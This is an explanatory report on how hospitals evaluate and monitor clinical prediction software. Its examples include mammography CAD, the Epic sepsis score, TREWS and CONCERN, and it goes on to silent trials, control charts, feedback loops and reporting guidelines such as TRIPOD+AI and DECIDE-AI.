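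The mammograms were not randomly assigned to be read with or without CAD, and clinics with CAD may have differed from those without it. Comparing the same radiologists with and without CAD removes part of this problem. Among 107 radiologists who read mammograms both ways, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. But they read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's overall cancer rate, these would include about 230 cancers, so the gap amounts to about 15 cancers. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result. If it is real, errors of omission are a likely cause, because in an earlier experiment they cite, radiologists more often passed over a visible lesion when the software had not marked it.

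Early laboratory studies had made CAD look much better because they counted how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms. In a clinic, the radiologist also has to dismiss the false marks. On the most optimistic view Lehman and colleagues considered, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women and put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their mammograms.

A British randomised trial had results more favourable to computer-aided detection (CAD). *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) enrolled 31,057 women and compared one radiologist using CAD with the usual two radiologists. The single reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and the pair found 199, though the single reader recalled slightly more women. The trial did not test a single reader without CAD, so it can't show how much the software contributed.

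The old figures are a poor guide to the accuracy of current mammogram-reading software. Today's software learns from far more images and can grade a whole examination, and radiologists in the MASAI trial found more cancers with it. The history of CAD's adoption is more relevant. A payment rule led to nationwide use of CAD before large studies had tested it. Lehman and colleagues published their large study 17 years after CAD was approved, when it cost more than $400 million a year.

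### The Epic sepsis score

Epic Systems supplies electronic record software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the score on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The area under the curve was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the score flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 stays in which the patient developed sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

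Clinicians learned even less from the alerts than one would expect from these figures, because doctors had already begun to treat many of the patients. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so at best about one alert in 38 identified a septic patient whose treatment was late.

Epic had calculated its own figures correctly, but with a different definition of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the company identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of federal agencies, and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic had in effect trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

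Other hospitals also had trouble with Epic's sepsis score. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the score performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the alert caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window at two emergency departments in Houston. Half of the alerts for septic patients came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

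### Predictions made after treatment began

A sepsis score can look accurate because it reflects what the doctor already suspects. Suppose a patient has a score of 3 at nine o'clock. At ten, a doctor suspects an infection and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The model uses antibiotic orders as an input, so the score rises to 9 and triggers an alert. At noon, laboratory results confirm that the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A study that includes every score before noon will count this as nearly two hours' warning, even though the doctor suspected an infection before the alert.

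Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They used each patient's highest score and varied only the time at which they stopped including scores.

| Scores counted | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
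| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first order that suggested treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition. Most of the model's apparent skill came from scores it produced after those orders.

The last row may understate the Epic score's performance. An early cut-off leaves the model with less information, and the performance of a simpler model that ignored clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Patients who never had such an order also kept receiving scores until discharge, so they had longer to reach a high one, which could help explain why the result was slightly worse than chance. Still, the Epic score's performance fell further than the simpler model's, which suggests that it depended more on clinicians'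 actions.

A sepsis warning may come too late to help even if it comes before the patient meets the formal definition. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition that many models learn to predict. Clinicians reading a vignette may suspect sepsis sooner than those on a busy ward, but a model that warns four hours before the patient meets Sepsis-3 could easily do so after an attentive doctor would have started treatment.

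An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using other workflows had published evidence that the model improved patient outcomes. One such study, by Cull and colleagues (2023), took place at a 746-bed trauma centre that first ran the score silently and then switched on the alerts. The odds of dying in hospital with sepsis were 44% lower in the second period.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, object that Cull's team identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff who are more alert to sepsis may record milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 recorded patients die in the first period. In the second, staff record 100 similar patients, of whom 20 die, and 40 milder cases, of whom 2 die. Mortality among recorded patients falls from 20% to under 16%, even though the hospital has not saved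 any additional lives.

The best evidence for the original score comes from a small randomised trial. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) assigned 598 emergency patients in Cleveland to usual care or to care in which the score also alerted the doctor and a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it, and patients in the alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital. Even a poor predictor can apparently speed up treatment when someone is responsible for acting on it. The trial covered only one emergency department, and the benefit may depend on having a pharmacist there to respond.

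### The revised score

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The new version uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version.

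Independent results from 2026 largely agree with that figure. The table includes results from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), which tested the version without local training at three hospitals near Boston. All the figures use the Sepsis-3 definition or a close variant and treat each hospital visit as one case.

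| Study | Hospital visits | Trained locally | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 in four health systems | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13%–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 in one health system | Yes | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 in one health system | No | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

Comparing these results with the 0.63 from 2021 would exaggerate the improvement, because the 2021 study included only admitted patients. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, two thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and almost none of those patients had sepsis. Including them raises the area under the curve, because a model can easily give someone with a sprained ankle a lower score than someone with pneumonia. Among patients admitted from the emergency department,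 the area under the curve was 0.75.

Wong and colleagues compared the two versions more fairly by running both on the same patients. The original had an area under the curve of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. The new version did better at every site and roughly doubled the share of alerts that were correct.

It also seems to depend less on treatment that has already begun. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate (a blood test often used for suspected sepsis), the area under the curve fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant decline, but their data don't fully support this. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the area fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped counting scores at the first lactate order.

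The hospitals in Wong's study were already using the new alerts, which could have made the model look better than it was. Sepsis-3 counts patients only if a clinician orders cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help a patient meet the definition. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by running the model silently. Their similar result suggests that the effect was small.

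Differences between hospitals remained large. Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of the sepsis cases that Wong and colleagues analysed, while Emory, in Atlanta, needed 37. The model is also unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the reported sensitivity of 60% there corresponds to only about 42% of all cases (0.60 × 0.70).

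A model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues tested one model on the same patients and obtained an area under the curve of 0.94 using criteria based on Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 using Sepsis-3 and 0.85 using a federal surveillance definition. When a hospital compares two published figures, the difference may come from the definitions of sepsis used.

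Clinicians receive alerts during a visit rather than a single result at the end, so Tuttle and colleagues also tested whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction. By this measure, the area under the curve fell from 0.86 to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for alert fatigue, lowered the area under the curve to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm suppressed a later correct one. The locally trained versions did better over similar periods, at 0.84 in Dutta's study and, over 12 hours, 0.81 to 0.85 at three of Wong's four sites and 0.75 at the fourth, Michigan.

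None of these three studies tested whether patients did better. After several years of follow-up studies, researchers know a lot about how accurate Epic's revised score is but very little about its effect on survival.

### Two favourable deployments

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, asks clinicians to confirm or dismiss each sepsis alert. Adams and colleagues (2022) monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 who had sepsis and whose alert came before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for symptoms and severity of illness, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

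The TREWS finding is an association between a prompt response to an alert and survival. Every patient in the analysis had an alert, so it does not show how many would have died without the system. Clinicians probably confirm alerts fastest when a patient has typical signs of sepsis, and those patients would have been treated promptly without the software. Patients with a confusing illness are more likely to wait and more likely to die. Statistical adjustment can account for differences in the record, but not for everything a doctor sees at the bedside. Suchi Saria, who led the research, also founded a company that sells the system.

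The CONCERN early-warning system has much stronger evidence. It estimates a patient's risk of deterioration from patterns in nurses' record-keeping, such as extra checks of vital signs, which often reflect worry that nurses have not yet put into words. In a year-long trial covering 60,893 hospital stays, Rossetti and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to use CONCERN or continue with usual care.

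Patients in the CONCERN units had a 36% lower risk of death at any given time in hospital (hazard ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78), and their stays were about a tenth shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, which fits the intended effect if staff noticed deteriorating patients earlier and moved them sooner.

Unlike the TREWS study, this trial used random assignment, which supports a causal interpretation of its result. A second trial would still be useful because a 36% reduction is very large for a system that only displays a risk level, staff knew which units had the system, and counting only in-hospital deaths leaves out patients who died soon after going home.

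Like the Epic score, CONCERN learns from what clinicians do, but this kind of input can be useful when it carries information from one person to another. A nurse's growing concern may be news to a doctor, whereas a doctor gains nothing from an alert triggered by their own antibiotic order. Researchers can distinguish between these situations with a trial of patient outcomes, but not with an accuracy figure.

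### How often does anyone look?

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of those got them from the company that supplied their record software. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% said they had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% said they had tested for bias. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them.

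A newer brief from the federal health information technology office reports use at 71% of hospitals in 2024. About four in five of those hospitals said they had evaluated accuracy, and a similar share reported some evaluation after installation. This may reflect real progress, but the two reports may not count evaluations in the same way. Both also relied on hospitals' own accounts, and neither survey checked the results of the evaluations, which could have ranged from a silent trial on thousands of patients to an afternoon spent reviewing the vendor's figures.

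*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined recalls among 950 devices that the FDA had authorised. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

Devices without clinical validation are common, so finding them among the recalled devices does not show that the lack of validation led to the recalls. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) found no published clinical validation data for 226 of 521 authorised AI devices (43%). To estimate the added risk, researchers need the recall rates of similar devices with and without validation. Recalls also depend on someone noticing and reporting a fault, so a faulty device that nobody studies may never be recalled. Recall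 data exclude tools such as the Epic score, which hospitals installed without FDA authorisation.

### Strong studies and well-known failures

There is strong evidence that a widely used tool can perform worse than expected, but it comes mainly from two products. The studies of mammography CAD and the Epic score covered hundreds of thousands of patients, and several independent teams reached similar conclusions. These studies don't show how often clinical models fail, because researchers tend to study tools that are popular or already under suspicion, and hospitals may drop a bad model without publishing anything.

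Much less of the evidence concerns patients' health. Of the sepsis and early-warning studies described here, only the Cleveland trial and CONCERN randomly assigned patients or units and measured outcomes, and both favoured the software. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review by Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), lists the shortage of prospective impact studies as one of the main obstacles to using these models. The case for follow-up therefore rests on many good measurements of accuracy for a few products, and on very few trials of how the tools affect patients.

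There is even less evidence that follow-up studies lead to better care. The Epic score is the most encouraging example. Its second version addressed several faults that outside researchers had criticised, and it performs better. But four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

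## How is a follow-up study designed and run?

Suppose a hospital admits 2,000 patients a month, and about 100 of them deteriorate, meaning they die or need intensive care. The hospital buys a score that estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating. It wants to know whether to switch the score on and, later, whether to keep it on, and no single study can answer both questions. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 review, sets out six stages for testing models that help choose heart-rhythm drugs. Much the same sequence suits this score once its developers have built it.

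| Stage | What the hospital does | New question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | Runs the score on its own past records | Does the score work on this hospital's patients? |
| Silent trial | Runs it on current patients and hides the results | Does it work on live data, and how many alerts would staff receive? |
| Small supervised use | Shows the alerts on one or two wards | What do clinicians do with them? |
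| Randomised or stepped introduction | Draws lots to decide which wards get alerts, or when | Do patients do better? |
| Continuous monitoring | Tracks a set of measures every month | Is the score still working? |
| Updating or withdrawal | Repairs the score or switches it off | Is the repaired score better than the old one, or than none? |

### From old records to live patients

External validation takes few resources because it uses existing records. *Toward real‐world deployment of machine learning for health care* (Yuan, 2024) describes three versions: applying the model unchanged, adjusting it first on a large set of local records, or feeding it local data gradually. The hospital should first test the unchanged model, since that is what it bought. If it then adjusts the model, it needs to test the adjusted version on patients whose records were not used for the adjustment.

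Testing on old records can make a model look better than it is. For example, an archived blood result may carry the time when the nurse took the sample, although the laboratory reported it two hours later. A score tested on the archive would then use the result before it was available. In a silent trial, the software can use only the data that has arrived. The heart-rhythm review recommends using this stage to check for missing data, delays and patients the model was not built for. According to El Arab and colleagues, models often performed worse in silent use than on old records.

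If the score has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%, it will produce about 280 alerts a month, 70 correct and 210 false. That is about nine a day, and the team responding to them can judge whether it could handle that many. Three months would include about 300 deteriorations, enough to measure the sensitivity to within about 5 percentage points. A hospital a quarter of the size would have about 75 deteriorations in the same period, which would widen the margin to about 10 percentage points.

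A silent trial also shows what happens to flagged patients when nobody acts on the alert. Once staff can see the alerts, the hospital can no longer collect this information, so it should keep the silent data as a baseline.

McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, call the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major gap. Silent trials vary widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the area under the curve, but far fewer checked the outputs against the actual clinical condition of patients at the site. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials, though Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that an international group is preparing some.

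A silent trial raises an ethical problem if researchers can see a warning that the ward staff can't. Yuan describes a study at Cincinnati Children's Hospital in which software looked for candidates for epilepsy surgery, and two specialists reviewed every patient it selected. That works for a decision that can wait. If a score warned of deterioration within hours, the reviewers would have to act immediately, and the trial would no longer be silent. The hospital should agree with its ethics board beforehand on whether anyone will look at the scores in real time. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that in the United States such studies usually qualify for a faster ethics review, but the board must also decide whether the software counts as a medical device.

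### From supervised use to a trial

None of this shows how clinicians will respond to the alerts. Wilson, Natali and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, argue that an evaluation can predict success in practice only if it asks people to respond to the tool. The hospital might therefore show the alerts on two wards for six weeks, with an observer who asks staff why they followed or rejected each one. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* recommends recording such decisions before researchers have established the model's accuracy. Two wards have too few deteriorations to show whether patients benefit, but observing them can reveal practical problems, such as alerts appearing on a screen that staff don't open.

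To find out whether patients benefit, the hospital needs a comparison group. It should randomise wards rather than patients, because a nurse who has learned from the alerts may also change how they treat patients in the comparison group. In a stepped introduction, every ward eventually gets the alerts, in random order. Comparing wards with and without alerts in the same month helps to separate the effect of the alerts from seasonal changes. Managers may also accept this design more easily than one that leaves some wards out. However, few wards without alerts remain towards the end, and staff who move between wards take their habits with them.

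Counting every transfer to intensive care as a failure would penalise the score, because a good alert may send a patient there sooner, as seems to have happened in the CONCERN trial. Death is a safer outcome to measure but a rarer one. If 2% of patients die and the hospital hopes to reduce this to 1.6%, the study needs about 17,300 patients in each group, by the usual formula, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 17 months of admissions, and randomising by ward would require more. A hospital with 500 admissions a month would need almost six years, so it would have to run the trial jointly with other hospitals.

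Yuan suggests trials that compare clinicians' accuracy and speed with and without a model. These trials are much smaller, but they don't show whether patients do better. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 trials, of which 70 (81%) had a positive main result. Most took place at a single centre, and researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing trials, so a hospital shouldn't expect the same success rate. Such trials are rare compared with the number of products. Only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026).

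### What to measure

After the trial, the hospital needs several measures because each misses something.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the share of missing blood tests | A broken data feed or a change in patients | Whether the change affects the predictions |
| Calibration | Risks that are too high or too low | Whether anyone uses them |
| Alerts per clinician | Excessive workload | Whether the alerts are right |
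| Overrides | How often staff reject alerts | Whether they were right to do so |
| Correct overrides | Whether staff catch the score's mistakes | Patients who had no alert |
| Patient outcomes | Benefit or harm | The cause |
| Results by patient group | Harm confined to one group | Small differences, because each group has few events |

Accuracy alone can't reveal overreliance, because it doesn't measure how staff use the score. Suppose the accuracy of the 280 monthly alerts stays the same all year. The table compares January with two possible outcomes in December.

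| | False alerts rejected | Correct alerts rejected | All overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 150 of 210 | 10 of 70 | 160 |
| December, if staff have begun to trust the score too much | 90 of 210 | 5 of 70 | 95 |
| December, if staff reject alerts without reading them | 120 of 210 | 40 of 70 | 160 |

The positive predictive value is 25% throughout. If staff have become too trusting, they follow 120 false alerts, up from 60. If they have stopped reading the alerts, they reject four times as many correct ones as in January, although the total number of overrides is the same. The hospital can distinguish these situations only by judging whether each override was correct, for example by having experts review a random sample without knowing what the clinician decided.

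Errors of omission require a different check. The score misses about 30 deteriorating patients a month. The hospital can measure how long staff take to respond to these patients and compare it with the delay for similar patients the score missed during the silent trial, when nobody was relying on it. If staff respond more slowly than they did then, they may be waiting for alerts.

### Control charts and chance

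Monthly figures always vary. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend control charts, which factories have long used to tell ordinary variation from a real change. A control chart plots a measure over time against two limits, and a point outside them prompts an investigation.

One useful measure is the ratio of observed to expected events, where the expected number is the sum of all patients' predicted risks. If the predictions are right and patients' outcomes are independent, the number of events varies from month to month with a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected number. In 95% of months, the ratio will therefore fall within these limits:

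Limits = 1 ± 1.96 ÷ √(expected events)

*An Overview of Current Statistical Methods for Implementing Quality Tolerance Limits* uses the same kind of chart to monitor rule violations in clinical trials, with limits from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. The last column below shows the average time before a hospital would see a month outside the limits if the true number of events rose to 20% above the prediction.

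| Expected events a month | Range due to chance | Average wait to notice a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 2 months |
| 25 | 0.61 to 1.39 | 5 months |
| 10 | 0.38 to 1.62 | 10 months |

A hospital with 25 expected events could see a ratio of 1.35 without good reason to suspect the score. The last row applies even to the large hospital if it monitors a group that makes up a tenth of its patients. It would do better to examine that group's results once a year, when about 120 expected events narrow the range to between 0.82 and 1.18.

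These limits also produce a false alarm about one month in 20, so a hospital has a nearly even chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and a higher chance if it charts several measures. Setting the limits at three standard deviations would almost eliminate false alarms. But with 100 expected events, the hospital would take about six months on average to notice the 20% rise, instead of two.

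A running total can help when events are few. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* applied cumulative sums, the method used in the Japanese colonoscopy study, to routine records of newborns in poor condition. The simplest version adds up observed minus expected events. Surgeons can read it without statistical training, as Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) note in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*. If a small hospital has 30 events a month instead of the expected 25, the total rises by 5 a month and reaches 20 after four months, just beyond what chance would usually produce. The large hospital's total reaches 20 in one month. In practice the limits have to be wider, because a total that is checked every month is more likely to cross them by chance at some point.

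Small hospitals can combine their data, but a fault at one hospital may then not show in the average. They can also rely more on inputs and alert counts, since every patient contributes to those, whether or not the patient deteriorates.

In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, a chart detected a change after only five patients. Their hypothetical model predicted blood pressure, which staff can measure in every patient within minutes, so this speed is unrealistic for a score that predicts uncommon events. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* charted a real tool for predicting blood culture results over 3,035 emergency visits. The share of patients admitted to hospital went outside its limits, but the tool's monthly accuracy stayed within them. A change in patients is a reason to check a model's performance, but it may turn out to be harmless.

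### Outcomes that come late or never

Some models predict events that are months or years away. Feng and colleagues suggest also monitoring how well a model predicts an earlier event, such as five-day survival for a model meant to predict 30-day survival. This gives a faster warning, but a model could keep predicting early deaths well while getting worse at predicting later ones, so the hospital still has to check the outcome the model was designed to predict once it is known.

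Other outcomes never become known because the prediction determines who gets tested. If only patients with a high score have a biopsy, nobody finds the cancers among those with a low score, and the model's sensitivity looks better than it is. Testing a random sample of low-scoring patients would correct this. The burden is small for a blood test, but a biopsy is hard to justify for someone who probably doesn't need one.

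### Outcomes changed by the alerts

Effective treatment can make a correct alert look false. Feng and colleagues therefore consider randomly withholding predictions from some patients the best way to get an unbiased estimate of a model's performance, but they say the ethics of doing so need to be examined.

If the hospital hides a random tenth of its alerts, it hides 28 a month. To measure the positive predictive value to within 5 percentage points, it would need about 290 hidden alerts, or ten months' worth. About 72 of them would be correct. If seeing the alert would have prevented one in five of those patients from deteriorating, hiding the alerts would have led to avoidable harm for about 14 people.

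Withholding alerts is easier to defend before a trial has shown any benefit, because nobody knows yet whether the alerts help patients. Even so, *Transforming sepsis management* points out that informed consent is more complicated when patients may be randomised to have useful warnings hidden. After a successful trial, the hospital would be withholding alerts it knows to work.

The hospital could instead estimate what would have happened without treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (2022) considers using only the patients who received standard care. This can mislead on its own, because clinicians tend to treat the sickest patients. One remedy is to give more weight to untreated patients who resemble those clinicians usually treat.

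| Flagged patients | Risk without treatment | Untreated | Events among untreated | Weight | Weighted events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 frail | 60% | 10 | 6 | 50 ÷ 10 = 5 | 30 |
| 50 robust | 20% | 40 | 8 | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 | 10 |
| All 100 | 40% | 50 | 14 | | 40 |

Among untreated patients, 14 of 50 deteriorated (28%), which makes the score look worse than it is. After weighting, the estimate is 40 of 100 (40%), the true figure. The method fails if clinicians treat every frail patient, because that leaves no untreated frail patients to weight more heavily. It also fails if clinicians choose whom to treat by something missing from the record, such as how a patient looks, and no one can test for this with the records alone.

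In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) point out that an accurate model makes the first failure more likely, because clinicians follow it more consistently. They simulated the use of a model that predicts readmission, in which clinicians could respond to a high predicted risk by booking an early follow-up appointment. After 500 patients, they abruptly raised the true risk and compared ways of detecting the change.

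Monitoring that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest method when risk rose for everyone, but among the slowest in some other cases. Its speed was partly due to treatment having made the model look worse before anything went wrong. Randomly assigning the appointments sped up detection only when risk had changed for the patients who got one. The most consistently powerful method checked whether predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients, and it worked about as well without randomisation. That makes it promising for hospitals that can't withhold care, but the simulated clinicians based their decisions only on recorded information, while real clinicians often use unrecorded information too.

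*AI as an intervention* recommends using similar causal estimates from old records to choose between models before an expensive trial. That seems better than using them to replace the trial, because the trial would still reveal a wrong assumption.

### Vendor updates and answers in prose

A vendor may change the software while the hospital is monitoring it. The hospital should record the version with every output, or it won't be able to tell a change in the software from a change in its patients. It can also keep a fixed set of past cases and run each new version on them before the update reaches the wards. Staff will then know if, for example, the new version flags 350 of the cases when the old one flagged 280. The fixed set becomes dated, however, so a major update needs another silent trial.

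Feng and colleagues (2022) expect hospitals and vendors to share this work, with hospitals making local adjustments and vendors making larger changes. A vendor can combine data from many hospitals but has an interest in finding that its product works, while a hospital can choose the measures that matter to it but has data only on its own patients.

LLMs are harder to monitor because two different answers may both be acceptable, and a mostly correct answer may omit something important. The usual method is to have experts review a sample of answers. If two clinicians each review 300 answers and spend ten minutes on each one, a round takes 100 hours of clinician time. Their standards may change over time, so they should regrade some old answers in each round. Otherwise, a rise in errors could mean only that the reviewers have become stricter. A second LLM could grade far more answers, but it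 may make the same mistakes as the first.

Feng and colleagues describe a similar problem with a model for delirium, which clinicians diagnose partly by judgement. The researchers updating the model had to check whether assessors agreed and hide the model's predictions from them. Similarly, reviewers of LLM answers should not know which version produced an answer or whether the clinician accepted it.

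### Repair or withdrawal

When a chart signals a change, the first step is to find the cause. If the ratio of observed to expected events jumps in the month when new monitors stopped sending breathing rates to the score, the hospital should repair the connection. Retraining the score instead would fit it to data without breathing rates, which the repair could restore.

If patients or treatments really have changed, the simplest repair is recalibration, which converts the old risks into new ones. For example, if patients with a predicted risk of 20% now deteriorate 10% of the time, recalibration can change their predicted risk to 10%. It needs relatively little data but usually leaves the ranking of patients the same. Retraining can correct more, but it needs more data and can pick up chance patterns. Feng and colleagues note that simple updates are often highly effective in medicine, where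 data accumulate slowly.

An update can also make a model worse. If developers retrain a model only on recent data, it may lose patterns it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. El Arab and colleagues cite a warning that adjusting a radiology model to one hospital can make it less accurate at others. They also report that no single updating method works best everywhere, and that experts recommend deciding in advance what will trigger retraining.

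There are no agreed thresholds for withdrawal, so the hospital has to choose its own before it sees the results, because afterwards it might be tempted to be lenient. It might decide to suspend the score if expert review finds that fewer than 15% of alerts are correct for two months in a row. It should keep the previous version ready, and warn staff before switching the score off, because some may have stopped looking for the signs it detected.

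### What DECIDE-AI and TRIPOD+AI cover

Reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose so that others can judge a study. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item guideline, with some items in several parts, for studies that develop or test a prediction model. It would suit the hospital's external validation and much of its silent trial. Researchers using it report which performance measures they chose, how the test patients differ from those used to build the model, and results for important patient groups with confidence intervals. They also report the treatments patients received, any updates to the model, and any steps taken to avoid influencing the people who judged outcomes.

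The DECIDE-AI reporting guideline covers the first small studies in which a tool affects real care. Its checklist has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones, and *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* used it to score published studies. Researchers following the checklist report the software version, how it displayed its outputs, what training users had, any errors or harm, and any changes to the tool during the study. They also report how often users disagreed with the tool and why, which would give readers some evidence of overreliance that an accuracy study can't provide. A comparison group is optional because studies this small can rarely show a difference in outcomes.

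*Beyond Time Saved* drew on the DECIDE-AI guideline to examine studies of AI scribes, which draft notes from a recorded consultation. DECIDE-AI was not written for such tools, but they too change during use and need safety monitoring. Two other guidelines, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, cover trial plans and results.

A study can follow a guideline and still be poor. Collins and colleagues state that their guideline is not a tool for judging quality. A hospital could complete every item for a silent trial that included only 12 deteriorations and still know very little about how well its score performs.

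### How much monitoring evidence exists

Hospitals have tested little of this, according to the 2026 review of reviews by El Arab and colleagues. One of the reviews it covers found 39 sources on monitoring the performance of clinical AI, but only nine described methods that anyone had tested or used in a clinic. Most of the others were opinion papers, simulations or narrative accounts. Three of the 39 discussed monitoring for fairness, and one described doing it in practice. Another review examined 25 frameworks for introducing clinical AI. Of these, 84% covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after deployment.

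*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a separate 2026 review, also found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models. Some hospitals probably monitor their tools without publishing the results, so these counts may understate how much monitoring takes place. But other hospitals can't learn from unpublished work which measures gave a useful warning or how many false alarms they caused.

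El Arab and colleagues add that most recommendations assume data systems and specialist staff that small or rural hospitals may lack. These hospitals also have the fewest events to chart. Several could share one monitoring team and use the same measures, while keeping a separate chart for each hospital so that a local fault remains visible.

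## What do computer scientists, clinicians and epidemiologists each contribute?

Suppose a hospital wants a model that predicts which surgical patients will develop a wound infection after they go home. The developers have five records for each patient, one for each day in hospital, and set aside a random fifth of all records for testing. A computer scientist should object to this test. For any record in the test set, the chance that the patient's other four records are all there too is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This means more than 99.8% of test records belong to patients the model has trained on, and it can score well just by recognising them. Computer scientists call this leakage, and avoid it by keeping all of a patient's records in either the training set or the test set.

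Computer scientists are also likely to find faults in the data pipeline, the chain of programs that carries results from the laboratory to the model. If the laboratory starts to report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, a normal value of 1 becomes 88, and the model would classify healthy kidneys as failing.

A surgeon might miss both faults but would ask what staff should do with the prediction. If the hospital has no nurse to visit high-risk patients at home, even a perfect prediction won't help them. If the prediction appears an hour after the patient leaves, staff can't use it to delay the discharge. Clinicians are also the most likely to recognise a rule that makes no medical sense, such as one that says asthma protects people with pneumonia.

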